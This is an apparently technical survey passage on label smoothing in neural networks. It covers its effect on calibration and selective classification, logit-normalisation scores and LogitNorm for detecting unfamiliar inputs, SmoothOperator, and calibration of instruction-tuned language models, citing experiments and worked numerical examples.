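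The conditions of this theorem exclude ordinary label smoothing. The theorem sets the smoothing strength to 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the variance of the gradient under the second label relative to that under the true label. The variance falls only if δ is below 1, which means a strength above one half. The usual strength of 0.1 corresponds to δ = 9, where the theorem guarantees no improvement. The large speed-up requires δ to be close to zero, so the second label must be much less noisy than the original. A good teacher network might supply such a label, but a uniform distribution contains no information about the picture.

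Xu and colleagues also propose using smoothing early in training and dropping it later, and report that this works well for ResNets. Once the targets are one-hot again, the loss no longer keeps the logits small. If smoothing helps even when it stops before training ends, its benefit cannot depend entirely on the final network's logits having a finite target. Agarwala and colleagues' experiments with temperature also suggested that the course of training matters.

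Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, treat the smoothing strength as a trade-off between estimating the labels accurately and regularising the network. Suppose that a share a of the training labels is correct and that the network fits its smoothed targets exactly, giving each stated label a probability p. If the test labels are all correct, the average test loss with two classes is

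−a log p − (1 − a) log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = a. With 10% of the labels wrong, the best target for the stated class is therefore 0.9. If 10% of the test labels are wrong too, the best target is 0.82, because confident predictions then meet more contradictions. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the measured test loss closely followed the predicted pattern across many combinations of label noise and smoothing strength.

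With clean labels, the formula gives p = 1, which means no smoothing, so it cannot explain a gain from smoothing on well-labelled data. It also explains little about accuracy, because a network that fits its targets exactly predicts the stated label for any p above one half. Varying p within that range changes the network's confidence and test loss but not its predictions.

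## What the largest logit says about errors, and what smoothing removes

A network's confidence matters even when it does not affect the predicted class, because people use it to decide which predictions to trust. A hospital might let a classifier label the scans for which its confidence is high and send the rest to a doctor. Experiments with label smoothing show that shrinking large logits can considerably harm such a system, so these logits are not mere excess.

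### Calibration and selective classification

Calibration concerns only whether confidence matches accuracy on average. In selective classification, the network declines the inputs it is least certain about. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. For a given coverage, risk depends on how the confidences rank the inputs, not on their values.

A made-up example with four images shows how the two can diverge. The networks make the same predictions with different confidence.

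| Image | Prediction | Confidence, network A | Confidence, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 99% | 75% |
| 2 | Right | 98% | 74% |
| 3 | Right | 96% | 73% |
| 4 | Wrong | 91% | 78% |

Networks A and B both classify three of the four images correctly, an accuracy of 75%. Network A's average confidence is 96%, so it is badly overconfident, but its only error is on its least certain image, and declining that image removes the error. Network B's average confidence is 75%, which matches its accuracy, but its most certain prediction is the wrong one, so it would have to decline all four images to avoid the error.

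Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, T, which improves calibration and leaves every prediction unchanged. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022), Wei, Xie and colleagues used it to lower a wide network's calibration error from 3.2% to 0.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 11.7% to 2.2% on CIFAR-100.

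With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change which of two images has the higher confidence. The cat photograph, with logits of 5, 3 and eight zeros, has a confidence of 84.1%. A photograph with a logit of 4 for one class and 0 for the other nine has 85.8%. At T = 2, the figures are 49.4% and 45.1%, so the order reverses. Confidence depends on all the logits, and one large competing logit affects it differently from many small ones.

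### Confident errors in smoothed networks

Label smoothing often improves calibration, as Müller and colleagues found, but it makes selective classification worse. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained a 50-layer convolutional network and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and another network to classify every pixel in the Cityscapes street scenes. Only the smoothing strength varied between training runs.

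Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the networks accepted most inputs. When they accepted fewer, the smoothed networks made more errors than those trained on one-hot targets, and stronger smoothing widened the gap. When Xia and colleagues capped errors at 1% of accepted ImageNet images, the smoothed networks had to reject nearly all the images. In one street scene, a smoothed network and a one-hot network both mislabelled part of the pavement as road. The smoothed network was extremely confident about those pixels, and the one-hot network was much less so.

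The same problem appeared in smaller experiments on CIFAR-100, film reviews and two sets of customer records. It was weaker on the customer records, where the networks made so few errors that the measurements were imprecise.

The problem was worse when the test images included sketches. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, then accepted only the 10% of images on which each network was most confident. The table gives the number of errors each network made on its 9,088 accepted images.

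| α | Convolutional network, photographs | Convolutional network, sketches | Transformer, photographs | Transformer, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 90 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 158 | 102 |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 196 | 161 |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 254 | 294 |

At the usual strength of 0.1, smoothing nearly tripled the convolutional network's errors and doubled the transformer's. This is partly because the smoothed networks accepted more sketches, which are harder to classify. But the convolutional network's error rate on the sketches it accepted also rose, from 6.4% to 17.8%.

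### Uneven pressure on the largest logit

Smoothing would not harm the ranking of predictions if the network fitted the smoothed targets perfectly. If an image belongs to a class with probability p, smoothing changes the target to (1 − α)p + α/K, which lowers high probabilities but keeps them in the same order. The harm must therefore come from images that the network fits poorly.

Xia and colleagues look for the cause in the gradients. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the extra term in the smoothed loss pushes the largest logit down by 0.09 if it belongs to the correct class, and up by 0.01 if it does not. If the network's prediction is wrong with probability e, the average extra push downwards is

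α(1 − e − 1/K)

Smoothing's average downward push on the largest logit is 0.085 for images with a 5% chance of error and 0.04 for images with a 50% chance, so it lowers that logit most where the prediction is most likely to be right. This imbalance also produces the error-amplifying term that MaxSup removes.

A gradient describes a single training step and doesn't determine where training ends, but measurements on test images support the argument. Xia and colleagues compared right and wrong predictions made with the same confidence. The largest logit tended to be higher for wrong predictions in the smoothed networks, but was about the same for both in the one-hot networks. The difference was clearest in the convolutional ImageNet network.

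In a smoothed network, the largest logit therefore contains information about errors that the confidence does not. It cannot come from a constant added to all the logits, because the average logit was close to zero in the network where it was measured. One possible source is the size of the second-largest logit. If we subtract the average from the cat photograph's logits, the largest is 4.2 and the confidence is still 84.1%. A photograph whose nine wrong classes have equal logits reaches the same confidence with a largest logit of only 3.5. At equal confidence, a higher maximum can thus indicate that the second-largest logit is also high, which is a reason to doubt the prediction.

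### Normalising the logits after training

Smoothing does not erase this information. Xia and colleagues recovered much of it with a method from Cattelan and Silva (2024), which replaces the usual confidence with

score = largest logit / (Σ|zₖ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

after subtracting the average from the logits. They chose p from the whole numbers 1 to 8 using held-out data. With p = 2, the cat photograph scores 0.80 and the photograph with nine tied rivals scores 0.95, so the cat photograph now ranks as less certain.

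The new score brought the smoothed networks close to the one-hot networks in selective classification, without changing their predictions. It made little difference to the one-hot networks, which fits the finding that their largest logit added no information beyond their confidence. Some confident errors remained in the street scenes. The score is also not a probability, so it cannot replace calibration.

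Xia and colleagues prove that adding the same positive amount to every logit lowers the score when all the logits are positive. The proof does not fully explain the improvement, because subtracting the average logit cancels any such addition. But they also found that, among test images with similar confidence, the score usually fell as the largest logit rose.

Logit size alone is a poor predictor of errors. Xia and colleagues tested a score called energy, which is based on the logarithm of Σ exp(zₖ) and depends mainly on the largest logit. It was much worse than ordinary confidence at separating correct from incorrect predictions, and smoothing made it even worse.

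### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Logit size can also help a network recognise inputs unlike its training data. Wei and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 and found that the norm of its logits kept growing, both on CIFAR-10 images and on house numbers from SVHN. The network became very confident about both.

LogitNorm divides the logits by their norm and by a constant τ before computing the training loss. For CIFAR-10, τ was 0.04, so the rescaled logits always had a norm of 25. Multiplying the original logits by a positive constant no longer changes the loss, so training cannot reduce the loss just by scaling them up. The network uses its original logits at test time, and their norm can still vary from image to image.

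Wei and colleagues compared LogitNorm with a penalty on the logit norm, a form of logit squeezing. They set each network's confidence threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, then measured how many unfamiliar images the network also accepted, averaged over six datasets.

| Training | Average norm, CIFAR-10 | Average norm, SVHN | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 49.52% |
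| With penalty on the norm | 1.90 | 1.74 | 57.62% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 15.65% |

The penalty and LogitNorm both made the logits much smaller, but the penalty made detection worse and LogitNorm made it much better. With LogitNorm, the norm was three times as large on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones, while with the penalty it was only 9% larger. Detection improved with LogitNorm because of this larger difference in norm. The penalty may not have been at its best, since Wei and colleagues report that training could fail when they made it too strong.

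LogitNorm barely changed accuracy, but its confidence was far too low, which gave it a calibration error of 67% on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling reduced this error to 0.4%, slightly below the 0.7% that one-hot training reached with the same correction.

### Smoothing that helps with unknown classes

Smoothing does not always make confidence less useful. In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained networks on half the classes in collections of bird, car and aircraft images, then tested whether the networks could reject images from the other half. They used smoothing only in the first stage of training, when a network learned features that group images of the same class. They then trained a linear classifier on these features with one-hot targets.

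With one such method, they measured how often the network was more confident about an image from a known class than about one from an unknown class. When the unknown classes were relatively easy to distinguish from the known ones, ordinary smoothing raised this figure from 74.9% to 76.7% for birds, from 77.1% to 80.3% for aircraft and from 86.4% to 88.5% for cars. When they were harder to distinguish, the figure improved only for birds. These results do not contradict those of Xia and colleagues, who smoothed the final classifier's targets as well and tested for errors on known classes.

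SmoothOperator itself gives each training image its own smoothing strength:

αᵢ = 2α / (1 + exp(s · (p_rival − p_correct)))

Here s is a positive constant, and the two probabilities are those of the most probable wrong class and the correct class. With α = 0.3 and s = 3, the cat photograph would get a smoothing strength of 0.54, or 0.06 if it actually showed a dog. So clearly separated images get the most smoothing, which increases the imbalance that Xia and colleagues blame for confident errors.

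Bahavan and colleagues nevertheless found small gains on a combined score for classifying known classes and rejecting unknown ones. Across four methods and three datasets, the score rose by an average of 0.6 points for the easier unknown classes and 0.5 for the harder ones. The largest gain was from 64.5 to 67.5, and some results got worse.

Most of the average gain did not depend on giving each image its own smoothing strength. When Bahavan and colleagues gave every image in a batch the batch's average strength, the score fell by only 0.18 points for the easier classes and 0.05 for the harder ones. The average strength rose as the networks became more confident, reaching 0.52 in one case, so stronger smoothing late in training may account for most of the benefit.

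### Language models and large vocabularies

A language model is also a classifier with one class for each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found that training such models to follow instructions makes them overconfident. They tuned three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing at 0.1, and tested them on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Smoothing lowered the calibration error in all 27 comparisons and changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points.

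In the later multilingual study by Huang and colleagues, smoothing limited the loss of calibration caused by tuning. On one set of exam questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a calibration error of 0.023 before tuning, 0.073 after tuning without smoothing and 0.038 after tuning with it. Its accuracy stayed between 43% and 44%. Tuning also made models more confident in Yoruba, a language missing from the tuning data, without making them more accurate. Both studies measured calibration and not selective classification, so smoothing may still make it harder to pick out the wrong answers.

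Smoothing helped less in Llama models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a limit on how confident a small model with a large vocabulary can be. If the model computes its logits from D activations, their norm cannot exceed a constant times √D, where the constant depends on the size of the weights and activations. To give one token probability p when the other V − 1 are tied, the model needs a logit gap of

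log((V − 1) · p / (1 − p))

A model that cannot produce gaps this large cannot become very overconfident, which leaves smoothing little to correct.

The formula suggests that vocabulary size matters less than the number of activations. Doubling the vocabulary from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens raises the gap required for 90% confidence from 14.0 to 14.7, whereas doubling the number of activations raises the limit on the norm by 41%. Training can also raise the limit by enlarging the weights.

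The results for Gemma2-2B are hard to reconcile with this explanation. The model has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and only 2,304 activations, yet smoothing lowered its calibration error on exam questions from 0.341 to 0.020 with one tuning dataset. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a function in the model that keeps its logits within fixed bounds. But by their own argument, such bounds should make overconfidence harder, so it remains unclear how much vocabulary size matters.
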